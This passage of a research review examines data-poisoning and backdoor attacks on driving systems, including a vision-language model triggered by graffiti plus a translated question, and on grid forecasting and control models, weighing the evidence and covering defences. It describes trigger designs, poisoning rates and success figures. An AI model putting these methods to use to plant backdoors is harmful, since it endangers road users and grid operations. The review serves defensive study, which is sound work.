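Here $e_{\max}$ is the car's greatest distance from the centre of the lane, $e_b$ is the distance at which its side first touches the line, and $W$ is its width. The simulated car was 2.09 metres wide, so about 1.3 metres of it entered the next lane with the PID controller. With the LQR controller, 43% of the car's width, or about 0.9 metres, entered the next lane.

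The design of the test guaranteed the clean car's score of 0%. Burbano and colleagues first found the disturbance at which a clean car would just touch the line, then applied the same disturbance to the backdoored car. The comparison shows how much the backdoor amplified the disturbance, but not whether a clean car would stay in its lane if the attacker used a stronger one.

The physical experiments were much smaller and involved only cruise control. One robot followed another in a laboratory at 1 metre per second, slower than normal walking pace. Burbano and colleagues installed the backdoored controller on the rear robot and ran three trials per attack. These trials were also closed-loop, and they confirmed that the rhythm could cause a collision outside a simulator. The researchers did not test the cruise-control or lane-keeping attack on a full-size car.

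### Finding and preventing the flaw

Burbano and colleagues then tested whether an automated search for dangerous manoeuvres would find the flaw. The search tool, Acero, controlled the leading car and tried to make the third car hit the second. In 30 runs per controller, taking more than 30 hours in total, it found one crash with the PID controller and none with the LQR. At each step, Acero chose the action that brought the two cars closest to a collision, whereas the trigger first lets the gap grow.

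An engineer could test for the backdoor more directly by plotting the controller's amplification at every frequency. The backdoor would appear as a peak, so the engineer would not need to guess the attacker's manoeuvre. Burbano and colleagues use such a plot to show that one of their defences works. However, the plot depends on a model of how the car moves, which the engineer would have to build from data the attacker had not altered.

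Their first defence, regularisation, adds a penalty when the software calculates the gains. For a PID controller the penalty is

$$\lambda\left(K_p^2+K_i^2+K_d^2\right)$$

where a larger $\lambda$ pushes the gains closer to zero and makes the controller less sensitive. With the best penalty they tried, the greatest amplification in PID cruise control fell from a factor of 1.46 to 1.11, and in PID lane keeping from 2.50 to 1.53. It removed the amplification entirely in LQR lane keeping but had no effect in LQR cruise control, where the factor stayed at 5.2. In the LQR method, the penalty applies to intermediate quantities and not to the gains themselves, so the software can still produce a controller with a sharp peak.

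The second defence is for LQR controllers. The engineer assumes that an attacker may have changed any value by up to a certain amount, and calculates gains that keep the amplification below a chosen limit in every such case. Burbano and colleagues made this calculation practical by proving that a single condition covers all of the infinitely many cases. In several simulations with this defence, the attacker could no longer cause a crash. The guarantee holds only if the real changes are no larger than the engineer assumed.

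This defence has an advantage over those for neural networks because a simple controller has few enough parameters for engineers to set a mathematical limit on its behaviour, whatever small changes an attacker makes to the data.

### A video model that predicts an empty road

In the driving system that *BadDreamer* attacks, a world model receives four video frames and predicts the next four. A second model then uses the world model's internal representation of the predicted frames to choose the car's path.

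The attacker can add clips to the data a developer uses to fine-tune the world model, but cannot change the second model or its training data. In each poisoned clip, the researchers inserted an oncoming delivery rider into the first four frames and left the next four unedited, without the rider. The world model learned to predict that this particular rider would disappear.

With 5% of the clips poisoned, the rider vanished from the predicted future in 92.5% of tests, compared with 18.8% for a clean model. In 86.2% of tests, the rider vanished and the second model also chose to keep going when it should have yielded, compared with 12.5% for the clean system. Halving the poisoning rate to 2.5% reduced the attack's success rate to 70.0%. The poisoned system performed about as well as the clean one on ordinary clips.

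An attacker would have to get edited video into the training set, for example through driving logs the developer obtained from someone else. Staging the scene on the street could not produce such clips, because a real rider does not vanish between frames. The labels would look normal because every future frame is genuine footage, so a reviewer would have to watch the clip to notice that the rider disappears.

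The backdoor also affected road users who did not match the trigger exactly. A rider in a different colour caused the full error in 24.6% of tests, and a bicycle in the trigger's colour did so in 31.4%. This could endanger ordinary cyclists, but it also makes the backdoor easier to find. A developer who tested the system with many different riders might notice that it ignored too many of them, even without knowing which rider the attacker had chosen.

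The test was open-loop, meaning that the researchers compared the car's planned path with the path it should have taken, but the car did not move. In a closed-loop test, the camera would keep recording the rider as the car approached, and the world model would keep making new predictions. The attack might continue to work because the rider would still be in view, or it might fail as the rider grew larger in the image. *BadDreamer* covers only one driving system and one kind of trigger, so it is also unclear whether the attack would work on a system that used radar or lidar.

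### Language models and learned driving policies

Some developers use vision-language models, which process images and text together, to answer questions about a driving scene, such as what the car should do next. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that combines two triggers, graffiti on a wall near the road and a question translated from English into another language. When both were present, the attack was designed to make the model insert the attacker's text into its answer.

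They tested two sizes of model with 2.5%, 5% and 10% of the fine-tuning data poisoned. The average success rate was 86.67% for the smaller model and 90.00% for the larger one. All the individual rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests there were few test cases.

The graffiti contributed much less than the paper's title implies. Alone, it succeeded an average of 30.00% of the time with the smaller model and 11.67% with the larger one. The translated question alone succeeded 85.00% and 95.00% of the time, and with the larger model it worked better without the graffiti than with it. A passer-by could paint a wall but couldn't change the language of the questions that a car's software sends to its model, so the result is weak evidence that graffiti could control a car.

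The attacker in this experiment poisons the questions and answers used for fine-tuning. The method also specifies which parts of the model to adjust during fine-tuning, which someone who only supplied data could not control. Wang and colleagues measured only the model's written answers and did not test their effect on a vehicle. A false answer would affect driving only if a planner acted on it, and developers can design the planner to treat such answers as advisory.

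Other work concerns driving policies trained by reinforcement learning. In offline reinforcement learning, the model learns only from a fixed log of earlier driving. Each entry records a situation, an action and a reward. An attacker who can edit the log could give a harmful action a high reward in entries that contain the trigger, and the model would learn to prefer that action when the trigger is present.

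Burbano and colleagues describe several backdoors in reinforcement-learning models. In some, the attacker alters what the model observes, for example by placing a patch in the camera image. In others, the attacker's own actions create the situation that triggers the backdoor. *Stop-and-Go*, a paper they cite, used a backdoor to cause congestion through a model that was supposed to reduce it. In that case, a corrupted policy could do harm without a crash by slowing down everyone behind the car.

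### Whether end-to-end designs remove checks

A modular driving system passes information from one component to the next in a form that engineers can inspect. If the perception software reports a rider, another program can check that report against the radar before the planner uses it. An end-to-end network may never produce a report to check. Wang and colleagues similarly claim, without testing it, that modular systems keep risks in separate compartments, whereas a vision-language model processes sensor data and control logic together.

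The other experiments suggest that separating the components does not provide much protection by itself. In *BadDreamer*, the model that chose the path had learned only from clean data, but it relied on the world model's predictions and so repeated the error. In *BADControl*, correct perception and planning could not prevent the crash because the corrupted component was the controller, and nothing after it checked its commands.

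A component can catch such an error only if it has information from a source the attacker has not corrupted and is able to override the others. End-to-end designs tend to lack such a component, but developers can add one. For example, they could run an ordinary obstacle detector alongside the network and reject any path that passes through an object the detector finds. In the *BadDreamer* tests, such a check might have stopped the car from driving at a rider who was still plainly visible to the camera.

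None of these papers trained a modular system and an end-to-end system on the same poisoned recordings and compared how often each one crashed. They therefore support the conclusion that end-to-end designs offer fewer places to check, but not that they are always easier to poison. An added detector would also have to learn from different data than the main network, because the same false examples could corrupt both if they were trained on the same archive.

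## Does a misread sign become a crash?

A misread stop sign or red light usually has to get past several checks before it causes a crash. The car takes many pictures of the sign or light, may have it on its map, and may have other sensors, an emergency brake or a human driver. In some simulations, such checks completely blocked attacks that had worked well on images. But these checks work best against intermittent errors, and a backdoor can cause an error that lasts as long as the trigger is in view.

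Most of the evidence comes from test-time attacks, such as stickers on signs. The planner receives the same wrong answer whether a sticker or corrupted training caused it, so findings about what happens after a misreading also apply to poisoning, though not findings about how often misreadings occur.

### Voting across frames

A car can compare several images before it acts. Suppose it looks at ten frames and accepts a reading only if at least six agree. If each frame has an independent chance $p$ of giving the same wrong reading, the chance that the car accepts it is

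$$P(\text{six or more wrong})=\sum_{k=6}^{10}\binom{10}{k}p^k(1-p)^{10-k}$$

| Chance of an error in each frame | Chance that six or more of ten are wrong |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.015% |
| 30% | 4.7% |
| 60% | 63% |
| 90% | 99.8% |

If a model misreads 10% of frames, the vote would give the wrong result about once in 7,000 approaches. If a trigger raises that rate to 90%, the vote almost always confirms the error. Voting therefore weakens attacks that cause errors in fewer than 55% of frames but strengthens those that cause errors in more than 60%.

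The figure of 0.015% is a best case even for accidental errors, because errors in real frames are not independent. Glare or dirt can spoil all ten frames at once.

### From missed detections to missed stops

Many driving systems use a tracker instead of a simple vote. The tracker starts to follow an object once the detector has found it in several consecutive frames, and drops it only after several consecutive misses. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) tested whether published attacks on stop signs could get past a tracker, a planner and a controller.

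The researchers printed the altered signs, filmed them from 45 to 4 metres away, and measured how often each detector missed them at each distance. They then used those rates in a driving simulator, where a car approached a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph. The most effective attack made its detector miss the sign 71.2% of the time, but no attack made the car cross the stop line in any run.

The reason was that the car needed only about 15 metres to brake at 30 mph. One of the attacks hid the sign fairly well beyond 20 metres, but between 15 and 20 metres the detector still found it in 90.4% of frames, so the tracker registered the sign in time for the car to brake. The 71.2% figure also overstates the attack's effect, because it is an average over nine distance ranges, and in the five farthest the detector could not find an unaltered sign either. At the distances that mattered for braking,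 the same attack succeeded only 33.1% of the time.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to work at those distances. The car crossed the line in about 70% of runs on average, and in every run for some combinations of detector and speed. The earlier attackers had optimised for the wrong distances, and the rest of the driving system was less of an obstacle than the first result suggested.

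That first result also depended on hard braking. In a further test at 35 mph, one of the original attacks never succeeded when the car could brake at 6 metres per second squared. When the car braked at 3.4, it crossed the line in 20% of runs with one common tracker setting and in 50% with another. The simulator also dropped detections at random. If real misses tend to come in long streaks, a tracker would lose the sign more often than it did in the simulator.

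*Dynamic Deception* distinguishes model-level tests, which ignore what the car does, from system-level tests, which check whether the model's failure makes the car malfunction. Research on poisoned sign recognition uses almost only model-level tests. Even *Safety2Drive* (2025), a benchmark built around dangerous driving scenarios, reports only whether its backdoors make the object detector misrecognize objects. Backdoors that succeed on more than 90% of stored images could probably defeat a tracker if they worked equally well at braking distance, but nobody has measured whether they do on a complete car.

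### What happens when a car remembers signs

Test-time attacks have also been much less successful against cars already on sale than against research models. *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) did report fooling the sign recognition of a new 2021 car. But *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, tested published attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems and found much lower success rates than expected overall, although an attack could work every time against certain functions.

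The study suggests that a major reason may be a common design it calls spatial memorisation. Once the system has recognised a sign, it keeps the result in memory even if the camera no longer recognises the sign.

This makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. Suppose the car gets $n$ independent looks at a sign, and a single recognition is enough for the system to remember it. If an attack hides a real sign with probability $h$ at each look, and a fake sign fools the system with probability $f$, then

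$$P(\text{hidden throughout})=h^n\qquad P(\text{fake accepted})=1-(1-f)^n$$

Suppose a car checks for a sign ten times as it approaches, and an attack's chance of working is independent each time. An attack that hides a real sign must work on all ten checks, so one that works 70% of the time succeeds on 2.8% of approaches. A fake sign has to fool the car only once, so one that works 10% of the time succeeds on 65% of approaches.

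A backdoor that turns a stop sign into a speed limit sign has to make the car miss the stop sign and detect a speed limit sign that isn't there. If the car recognises the stop sign even once before the trigger becomes visible, it may keep that sign in memory and brake. A trigger that works only within a few metres, like the fluorescent ink in Wu and colleagues' experiment, would therefore probably fail. If the trigger works from the moment the sign becomes legible, the car never recognises the stop sign and stores the false speed limit sign instead. If the car has stored both signs, its response depends on the manufacturer's rules.

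Memory of earlier frames helps little at traffic lights. A car cannot rely on a green light it detected ten seconds ago, so it has to prioritize recent frames, all of which may contain the trigger.

### Maps, route rules and other sensors

A stored map can protect a car from a misread stop sign if the planner stops wherever either the map or the camera indicates one. A poisoned camera model would then make no difference at a mapped sign, but it would still matter at new or temporary signs, such as those at roadworks, and in cars that don't use detailed maps. The map can give a traffic light's location but not its colour. Lidar does not help much either, because it measures distance and cannot tell red from green.

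*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that designers of self-driving cars have to allow for misread signs even without an attack, because no detector is perfect and some junctions have lost their signs. This is a good reason to expect some safeguards, such as slowing down at any junction where the car cannot see the crossing traffic. But a design that can handle one missed sign in a thousand may fail when every car misses the same sign.

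In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) placed misleading printed patches in the CARLA simulator and tested three complete driving programs without changing their code. Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three.

Patches designed to steer the car off course changed the model's predictions, but the car stayed in its lane. One program, TCP, compares the predicted path with the next GPS point on its route and steers towards that point if the two differ too much. When Wong and colleagues switched this rule off, the car left its lane. The rule alone made a steering attack on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town. The attack on another program, NEAT, failed even without the rule, probably because of how its controller turned the predicted path into steering commands.

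These checks protected the car's direction, but a car can run a stop sign while staying on its route, so a GPS rule would not detect the error. The three programs relied on cameras without lidar, so the test does not show how an additional sensor would have affected the results.

Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, attacked two programs that combine cameras with lidar. They blurred the camera images, added interference or inserted ghost objects. They left the lidar data alone, but the driving score still fell by 99% in the worst case.

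However, a low driving score does not necessarily mean a crash. The score is

$$DS=R\times\prod_j p_j$$

where $R$ is the percentage of the route that the car completes and each $p_j$ is a penalty for one violation, such as 0.7 for running a red light or 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian. A car that stops safely after 1% of the route and stays there scores 1 out of 100. Sahu and colleagues used a single route of 1,130 metres and disturbed the whole camera image, which is a much larger disruption than one misread sign.

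Information from other vehicles can help a car see around obstacles, but it can also be false. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), researchers corrupted the positions that cars shared in a closed-loop simulation. On nine of 12 clear roads, the targeted car braked for a vehicle that was not in its lane, losing about half its speed within a second on average. In a second test, false data made a stopped vehicle in the car's path appear to be out of the way, and in the worst case the car kept driving towards it at 22 km/h. The researchers' own defence, PoseGuard, detected the attack in all 22 runs.

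An error can also persist through many rounds of planning. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) diverted a simulated car to a destination they chose on 34 of 39 routes by showing it changing images from a vehicle in front. The car replanned continually but never recovered its original route. They adjusted the attack as the car moved, so the result does not show that a fixed mark on a sign would work for as long.

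### Emergency braking and human drivers

An automatic emergency brake responds to obstacles, not signs, so after a car has missed a stop sign, the brake can help only when another vehicle or a person comes close to the car's path. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes hard, at 6 metres per second squared, needs about 16 metres to stop, so it could not stop in time if a van appeared from behind a building ten metres ahead.

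*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) tested OpenPilot, a program that steers a car and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead while a person supervises. Emergency braking prevented up to 100% of forward collisions. Driver intervention prevented between 40% and 69% of accidents, depending on the attack, and was least effective when the car had to brake rapidly. Against a mixed attack, drivers alone prevented 69% of accidents, but adding emergency braking lowered that to 50% to 52%.

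The tests covered following distance and lane position, but not junctions, where the other vehicle comes from the side. The cruise-control crashes in Burbano and colleagues' simulations also provide no evidence about emergency braking, because the simulated cars didn't have it.

A driverless car may instead request help from a remote worker, but this only works if the car detects that it is unsure and the worker answers correctly. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a driverless car run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, that stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026. The car sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", although the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles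 passed the bus, and there was no crash. A car with a backdoor might not send a question at all, because its model may assign high confidence to the false answer.

### One model in many cars

Human drivers make different mistakes at different times, but cars running the same model tend to make the same mistake in the same situation. Suppose 1,000 cars pass a marked stop sign every day, and one in every 1,000 missed stops leads to a collision. A clean model that misses one stop a day would cause a collision about once every 1,000 days, while a poisoned model that misses 900 a day would cause one almost every day.

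The checks can therefore keep 99.9% of missed stops from becoming crashes and still leave a serious danger if enough cars encounter the trigger. A trigger that is already on the roads, such as a common vehicle, would reach the most cars, but the developer would be more likely to come across it in testing.

Shared software also makes a fault easier to fix. Once engineers find the cause in one car, they can send a fix to every car or stop the whole fleet.

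### Faults that have already reached the road

Waymo's school-bus recall is a documented case of a fault shared by a whole fleet. The fault was accidental, and nobody has suggested that poisoning caused it. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, Waymo reported that its cars would stop or begin to stop for a school bus, then set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing. A software release of August 20, 2025 had changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, so the software sometimes determined that the car was blocking the bus and should move out of its way.

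The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. Waymo deployed the software broadly in mid-September. The first known case occurred on September 22, its engineers found the cause in October, and every car had the correction by November 17. So the fault reached the road despite the company's checks before release and remained there for about two months.

Waymo reported 12 police citations and no collisions, and said the sensors that detect and avoid people had kept working. This supports the view that an unsafe decision often does not become a crash. But even if one in ten passes of a stopped school bus led to a collision, there would be a 28% chance of no collisions in 12 passes. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) quotes a letter from the Austin school district, which said a student was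 still in the road in one case. NHTSA told Waymo that similar earlier incidents were likely, given that the fleet was driving two million miles a week.

The problem continued after the correction, and the Austin incident with the remote worker happened two months later. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that in November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the recall was adequate, because most of the violations had occurred after Waymo said the correction was complete. Waymo said it had received no citations since March 2026.

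Three other Waymo recalls show different points at which a driving system can fail:

- In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), cars could enter freeway construction zones at speed, in some cases because they had failed to recognise them.
- In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), cars on faster roads could detect a flooded lane and slow down, but not stop.
- The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes a recall that followed a collision. A car had obeyed a police officer's directions, but then something blocked its view of the officer.

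AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* adds that the officer had signalled the car to stop. Cross-traffic then hid the officer, and the car rolled forward into a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The sign memory in the commercial cars, by contrast, kept a reading after the sign had disappeared. The crash shows that collision avoidance can fail when the other vehicle is out of sight until the last moment.

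These recalls show that a fault can get through a major company's testing and affect its whole fleet, and that a car can act dangerously even when it has recognised what is in front of it. They do not show how often a poisoned model would cause a crash. Any comparison also has to allow for how well the cars drive otherwise. Waymo says its cars have 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, and NPR notes that two independent analyses support the claim that the cars are safer.

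### A closed-loop test on a production car

A carmaker could find out how often a misread sign leads to a crash only by letting a poisoned model drive one of its production cars on a closed track. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) also argues for closed-loop tests on real hardware, because attacks that fool a component often don't affect the vehicle. The company would keep the poisoned software off its public fleet, and an engineer outside the test car could stop the car.

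The work could begin in simulation. *MetAdv* (2025) describes a platform that supports three stages: testing the driving software alone, then the car's actual hardware, and finally a real vehicle, all linked to a simulated environment. For the track tests, a soft dummy car on a moving platform could cross the junction as the test car arrived. In each approach, engineers would record whether the planner received the wrong sign in time to affect braking, whether the car crossed the stop line without stopping, and whether it hit the dummy. The counts give the two missing links between a misreading and a crash:

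$$P(\text{missed stop}\mid\text{misread})\approx\frac{N_{\text{missed stop, misread}}}{N_{\text{misread}}}\qquad P(\text{collision}\mid\text{missed stop})\approx\frac{N_{\text{collision}}}{N_{\text{missed stop}}}$$

where $N_{\text{collision}}$ counts only collisions after a missed stop. If the poisoned model misread the sign in only 5% of approaches, 1,000 approaches would provide just 50 misreadings. Engineers could get more by feeding false readings directly into the planner. They would still need the poisoned model to learn at which distances the errors occur and how long they last.

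Testers would repeat the test after removing the sign from the map, then with the sign memory off, then with emergency braking off, to find out which check had stopped the car. Traffic lights would need separate tests, because maps and memory protect less against misreading them. Independent testers should choose the signs and junctions, since Fernández Llorca and colleagues warn that manufacturers can tune a car to standard test objects without making it safer in ordinary traffic.

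If the complete car stopped at almost every marked sign, even when the sign was missing from the map, poisoned sign recognition would be a minor danger for that model of car. If it stopped only at mapped signs, the danger would be mainly at new and temporary signs. If, with every check switched on, it regularly crossed the line and hit the dummy, the attack would be a practical threat to anyone at the junction, provided an attacker could get the poisoned data into training.

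## What poisoning does to grid forecasts, dispatch and control

Researchers have poisoned learned models that forecast electricity demand, set the output of generators, control equipment, and detect faults or attacks. Many of the models then made large errors, in one study despite software that screened the data for outliers. However, most of the experiments gave the attacker a lot of knowledge or a lot of control over the data, and they used small simulated grids or public datasets, not a utility's own models.

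### Load forecasts

Liang, He and Chen (2019), in *Poisoning Attack on Load Forecasting*, used records from the Global Energy Forecasting Competition of 2012 for their attack, which worsened load forecasts despite outlier screening. They began with multiple linear regression, which predicts demand as a weighted sum of inputs such as temperature and the hour of the day. Its weights have an exact solution:

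$$\hat{\theta}=(X^{\top}X)^{-1}X^{\top}y$$

Each row of $X$ holds the inputs for one past hour, and $y$ lists the demand recorded in those hours. If an attacker adds false amounts $\Delta y$ to the recorded demand, the weights shift by

$$\Delta\hat{\theta}=(X^{\top}X)^{-1}X^{\top}\Delta y$$

The attacker can therefore calculate how a set of false records will change the model without retraining it. Liang and colleagues derived a formula that estimates the model after each round of poisoning, which eliminates most of the computation needed to find damaging changes. They then used the solution for the regression model as a starting point for attacks on other models, including neural networks.

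The same algebra suggests that some hours are far more useful to an attacker than others. In ten years of hourly records, perhaps only 50 readings come from evenings of extreme heat, when the grid is under most strain. Falsifying ten of them would alter 0.01% of the archive but a fifth of the data on those evenings. Outlier filters are also least reliable on these readings, because genuine readings from a heat wave look unusual too.

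An attacker can cause large forecast errors without poisoning the training data. Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, assumed that the operator protects the trained model but downloads weather forecasts from an outside service. Changing those temperatures by up to 4°F raised the average error of three neural networks that forecast Swiss demand from 1.5–1.7% to 9–13%. Because this attack happens at test time, the forecasts would recover as soon as the unaltered temperatures returned, whereas a model trained on falsified records would keep making errors.

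### Forecasts trained across smart meters

*A Secure Federated Learning Framework for Residential Short Term Load Forecasting* (Husnoo, Anwar and colleagues, 2022) tests poisoning attacks on a load-forecasting model that ten participants trained by federated learning. The experiment used a year of half-hourly records from 300 customers of Ausgrid, an Australian electricity distributor. Each participant held the training data of 21 customers. In one attack, some participants trained on false data. In another, they sent false updates to the central server.

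The researchers compared ordinary training with a defence in which each participant sends only the sign of each parameter change (up or down), not its size. A poisoned participant then has one vote in ten on each parameter, however extreme its data is. The table gives the average percentage error of the forecast.

| Poisoned participants | False data, ordinary training | False data, signs only | False updates, ordinary training | False updates, signs only |
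|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7% | 9.7% | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| 1 of 10 | 18.2% | 10.1% | 20.1% | 9.9% |
| 2 of 10 | 25.7% | 12.2% | 27.1% | 10.8% |
| 3 of 10 | 38.9% | 17.3% | 42.2% | 14.1% |

One poisoned participant out of ten almost doubled the error under ordinary training. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that data poisoning did little harm to federated learning, but they thought an attacker could realistically control at most 0.1% of the participants in a very large system. With ten participants, the smallest possible attack is 10%, which would mean 100,000 corrupted meters in a network of a million. Husnoo and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knew the training data, the algorithm and the model's design.

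An 18% error in this test would not make a regional forecast wrong by 18%. Small groups of homes are hard to predict, which is why the error was already 9.7% with no attack, compared with under 2% for all of Switzerland. When a utility adds up many small forecasts, errors in opposite directions cancel. The published figures give the size of the errors but not their direction, so they do not show how much error would remain in the total.

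The 2024 review by Agah and colleagues describes a second federated load forecast that failed when participants sent poisoned updates. It also describes an attack on the weather and other environmental data used to forecast a power plant's output. In *Bi-level Poisoning Attack Model and Countermeasure for Appliance Consumption Data*, Billah, Anwar and colleagues (2021) corrupted the readings that household appliances send to a server, then poisoned the regression model trained on them. They advised keeping the poisoning rate below 25%, because an attacker can normally alter only a small part of the data.

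### Backdoors in forecasts

In all of these attacks, the forecast is wrong most of the time, so a utility that compares its forecasts with actual demand might notice. A backdoored forecast would be accurate until a particular pattern appeared in recent readings, and would then follow a shape the attacker had chosen. In *Mind the Intention*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) built such an attack, GridTroj, on forecasts for solar panels and other small power sources connected to local distribution networks.

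Earlier backdoors of this kind tried to bring the forecast as close as possible to a simple false pattern. GridTroj instead aims at the harm that the false forecast does when the network operator plans with it. If $\hat{Y}$ is the forecast and $J(\hat{Y})$ is the cost of running the network on that forecast, the attacker wants to make

$$J(\hat{Y}_{\text{triggered}})-J(\hat{Y}_{\text{clean}})$$

as large as possible. A 10-megawatt error at three in the morning may cost almost nothing, while the same error at the evening peak may force the operator to buy expensive power. In one comparison, GridTroj distorted the forecast less than an earlier backdoor did but caused a larger operating loss. A utility that judges its model by average forecast error could therefore overlook the more harmful of two attacks.

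GridTroj's attacker does not need to know the model's design, but has to supply poisoned training data, observe the outputs of the forecasting and planning software, and later insert the trigger into the model's input readings. An attacker who can alter those readings could also try a test-time attack like the one on the Swiss forecasts, without poisoning anything. The backdoor's advantage is control over the timing and shape of the error. In some earlier studies of poisoned forecasts, researchers altered half of the training examples, which Chen and colleagues criticise as too conspicuous.

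### Neural substitutes for optimal power flow

Grid operators often solve the optimal power flow problem every 15 minutes. In its simplest version, which ignores voltage and losses, the software looks for the generator outputs $P_i$ that solve

$$\min_{P}\sum_i C_i(P_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i P_i=\sum_j D_j,\quad P_i^{\min}\le P_i\le P_i^{\max},\quad |F_l|\le F_l^{\max}$$

where $C_i$ is the cost of running generator $i$, $D_j$ is the demand at place $j$ and $F_l$ is the flow on line $l$. Conventional solvers work towards the answer in many steps. A neural network can learn from solved examples to go from demand to generator outputs almost at once, but nothing in ordinary training forces its answer to respect the limits.

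After their 2024 review, two of its authors and a colleague carried out the kind of experiment that it had called for. Agah, Li and Mohammadi (2025), in *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality*, poisoned three neural substitutes for optimal power flow, which differ in how they treat the limits:

- The penalty method adds a cost during training whenever an answer breaks a limit, so the network learns to avoid doing so but can still do it.
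- DC3 calculates some of the outputs from the others so that supply matches demand, then moves the answer towards the permitted range in a fixed number of steps, usually ten.
- LOOP-LC converts whatever the network produces into a point inside the permitted range, so its answer cannot break a limit.

The training set had 200 examples from a simulated grid with 200 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. The attacker knew the dataset and roughly how the network was built. The attack changed each recorded demand value by up to 75%, in the direction that most increased the model's error, and left the generator outputs unchanged. The attacker aimed to make the model call for more generation than the grid needed. For example, if an attacker cuts a recorded demand of 1,000 megawatts to 250 but leaves the corresponding 1,000 megawatts of generation unchanged, the model learns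 to pair low demand with high generation.

| Method | Average cost gap, clean | Average cost gap, poisoned | Average distance outside the limits, clean | Average distance outside the limits, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 11.4% | 220% | 0.06 | 30.0 |
| DC3 | 1.7% | 277% | 0.10 | 33.3 |
| LOOP-LC | 3.8% | 11.0% | 0 | 0 |

The cost gap is the difference between the model's result and the true lowest cost, as a percentage of the lowest cost. If the lowest cost were $100,000 an hour, poisoning would widen LOOP-LC's gap from about $3,800 to about $11,000 an hour. The other two methods were off by more than twice the lowest cost, and the grid could not carry out their answers.

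The failures of the penalty method and DC3 would be much easier to catch than LOOP-LC's. Finding the cheapest dispatch is hard, but a simple calculation shows whether a proposed dispatch stays within the limits, and an operator who ran it would reject the poisoned answers. LOOP-LC's answers would pass, so the operator might pay too much for months, though that is still far better than breaking the limits. The guarantee depends on the demand figure that the model receives in use. If that figure is also false, LOOP-LC will balance the grid for the false demand instead of the real one.

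Speed is a weak reason to prefer the less safe designs. The penalty method took 0.0002 seconds per calculation and LOOP-LC took 0.07 seconds, but the difference doesn't matter in practice to an operator who needs a new answer every 15 minutes.

### Whether a 75% change would pass unnoticed

Agah and colleagues limited changes to demand figures to somewhat less than a drop to zero or a doubling, because they reasoned that grid operators know roughly what values to expect and would notice changes that large at once. They added that a 75% change was hard to spot because most values in their dataset were much smaller than one.

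This is not very convincing, because a town that normally uses 100 megawatts would appear in the data as using as little as 25 or as much as 175, even though the values may look small on a screen. The attack also seems to have changed the whole training set, since the damage stopped growing only when every value had reached its limit.

A check much simpler than relying on an operator's intuition would probably expose the attack. In this version of the problem, generation equals demand in every genuine example, so a developer could total both for each example and look for a difference. Increases in one place might cancel decreases in another, but the attack was not designed to keep the totals equal. The developer could also rerun the conventional solver on a few of the 200 cases and compare the answers. Agah and colleagues identify the transfer of solved examples from one program to another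 as the point where an intruder could alter them. A digital fingerprint of the file would reveal any change made there.

Every level of poisoning that the researchers tried pushed the answers from the penalty method and DC3 outside the limits, although the weaker levels did so by less than the strongest. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these two designs are fragile, but only weak evidence that an attacker could exploit them undetected. A better test would limit the changes to a few per cent, keep supply equal to demand in each example and poison only part of the data. The researchers planned to repeat the work with the full alternating-current equations, which include voltage.

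### A proof about controllers designed from data

Engineers traditionally build a mathematical model of a machine or grid before designing its controller. Data-driven control skips the model and calculates the controller directly from a recorded experiment. Digge, Vanelli and colleagues proved in *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (April 2026) that an attacker who rewrites the recording can make every controller of a common type unstable.

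They considered a system that changes from one moment to the next according to

$$x_{k+1}=Ax_k+Bu_k,\qquad u_k=Kx_k$$

Here $x_k$ and $u_k$ are the lists of measurements and commands at step $k$, and $A$ and $B$ describe how the system behaves. The engineer does not know $A$ or $B$, so they send the system varied commands and record the resulting measurements to find a controller $K$ that makes disturbances die out. The attacker leaves the commands alone but replaces the recorded measurements with those the system would have produced if $A$ were $A+\delta I$, that is, if $\delta$ were added to each diagonal entry of $A$.

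The eigenvalues of the controlled system are the factors by which different patterns of disturbance grow or shrink at each step. A disturbance dies out if its factor is smaller than one in size. The engineer chooses $K$ so that every factor $\tilde{\lambda}$ of the false system meets that condition. But each factor $\lambda$ of the real system is $\tilde{\lambda}-\delta$, so if $\delta$ is at least 2 in size,

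$$|\lambda|\ge|\delta|-|\tilde{\lambda}|>2-1=1$$

and every disturbance in the real system grows.

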